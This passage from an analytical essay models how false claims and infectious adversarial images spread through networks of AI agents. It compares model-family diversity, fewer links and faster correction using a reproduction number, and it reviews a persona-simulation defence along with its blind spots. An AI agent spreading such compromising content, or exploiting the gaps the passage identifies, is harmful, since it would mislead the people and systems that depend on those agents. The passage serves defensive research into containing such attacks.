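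With c = 0.1, an agent needs 22 neighbours instead of 16, and the two requirements become incompatible at a q of about 0.38. With c = 0.2, no network of 32 agents reaches 90 per cent accuracy, and once c exceeds about 0.29, no network of any size does. *Hidden Clones* reports a correlation of 0.67 within families, which would cap accuracy at about 77 per cent, and 0.53 across families, which would cap it at about 81 per cent. Mixing families would therefore improve accuracy a little, but adding links would improve it less than in the original calculation. At a correlation of 0.53, going from 8 to 16 neighbours raises accuracy from 73 to 77 per cent and doubles R. Checking a claim against an outside record, such as the supplier register, could improve accuracy without adding a route for false claims.

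### Diversity, fewer links or faster correction

In *Software Monoculture*, seven years after co-writing the report on Windows, Schneier (2010) still thought diversity important, but considered protecting the systems already in use even more important. We can compare these options for agents using the next-generation matrix, K. Removing links that each carry the same exposure shrinks every entry of K, and so does correcting all agents sooner. Separating agents from the same model family only changes the probability that the affected contacts succeed from q_within to q_cross.

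The table gives R for four equal families with d = 10 under three assumptions about q.

| Measure | 0.4 within, 0.1 across | 0.175 for every pair | 0.1 within, 0.4 across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| No same-family contact | 1.0 | 1.75 | 4.0 |
| Half as many links, or correction twice as fast | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.625 |
| No same-family contact and correction twice as fast | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2.0 |

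Halving the number of links or the time to correction halves R whatever the pattern of adoption, while separating agents from the same model family can help a lot, do nothing or cause harm. Cutting links reduces R this much only if agents don't send the same messages through the remaining links.

In Niu and colleagues' model, R is proportional to the share of agents that do not already hold a correction, the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim before rejecting it, and the time a compromised agent stays active. Cutting each by 30 per cent would multiply R by 0.7³, or about 0.34, lowering it from 1.75 to 0.60 without changing any agent's model. Niu and colleagues do not say how an operator should divide a limited budget for checking among the three.

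Ma and colleagues' defence shows that fast correction can greatly limit infection even when every agent runs on the same model. Before each contact, an agent simulates conversations under several personas. If it keeps retrieving the same image and giving similar answers regardless of persona, the software searches the agent's album and deletes suspect images. Across the attacks in the main tests, at most 5.47 per cent of 128 agents were ever infected, compared with all of them without the defence.

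The defence wrongly flagged about 6 to 7 per cent of uninfected agents, and in a separate test the clean-up deleted about a fifth of the harmless images in the albums. The defence also relies on the malicious image dominating the agent's behaviour. A false claim about one supplier would affect only that supplier's invoices, so the same check might miss it. An hourly clean-up would also be too late to stop an agent that sends all its messages within a minute. A check before each message is sent could stop that spread, whichever models the recipients use.
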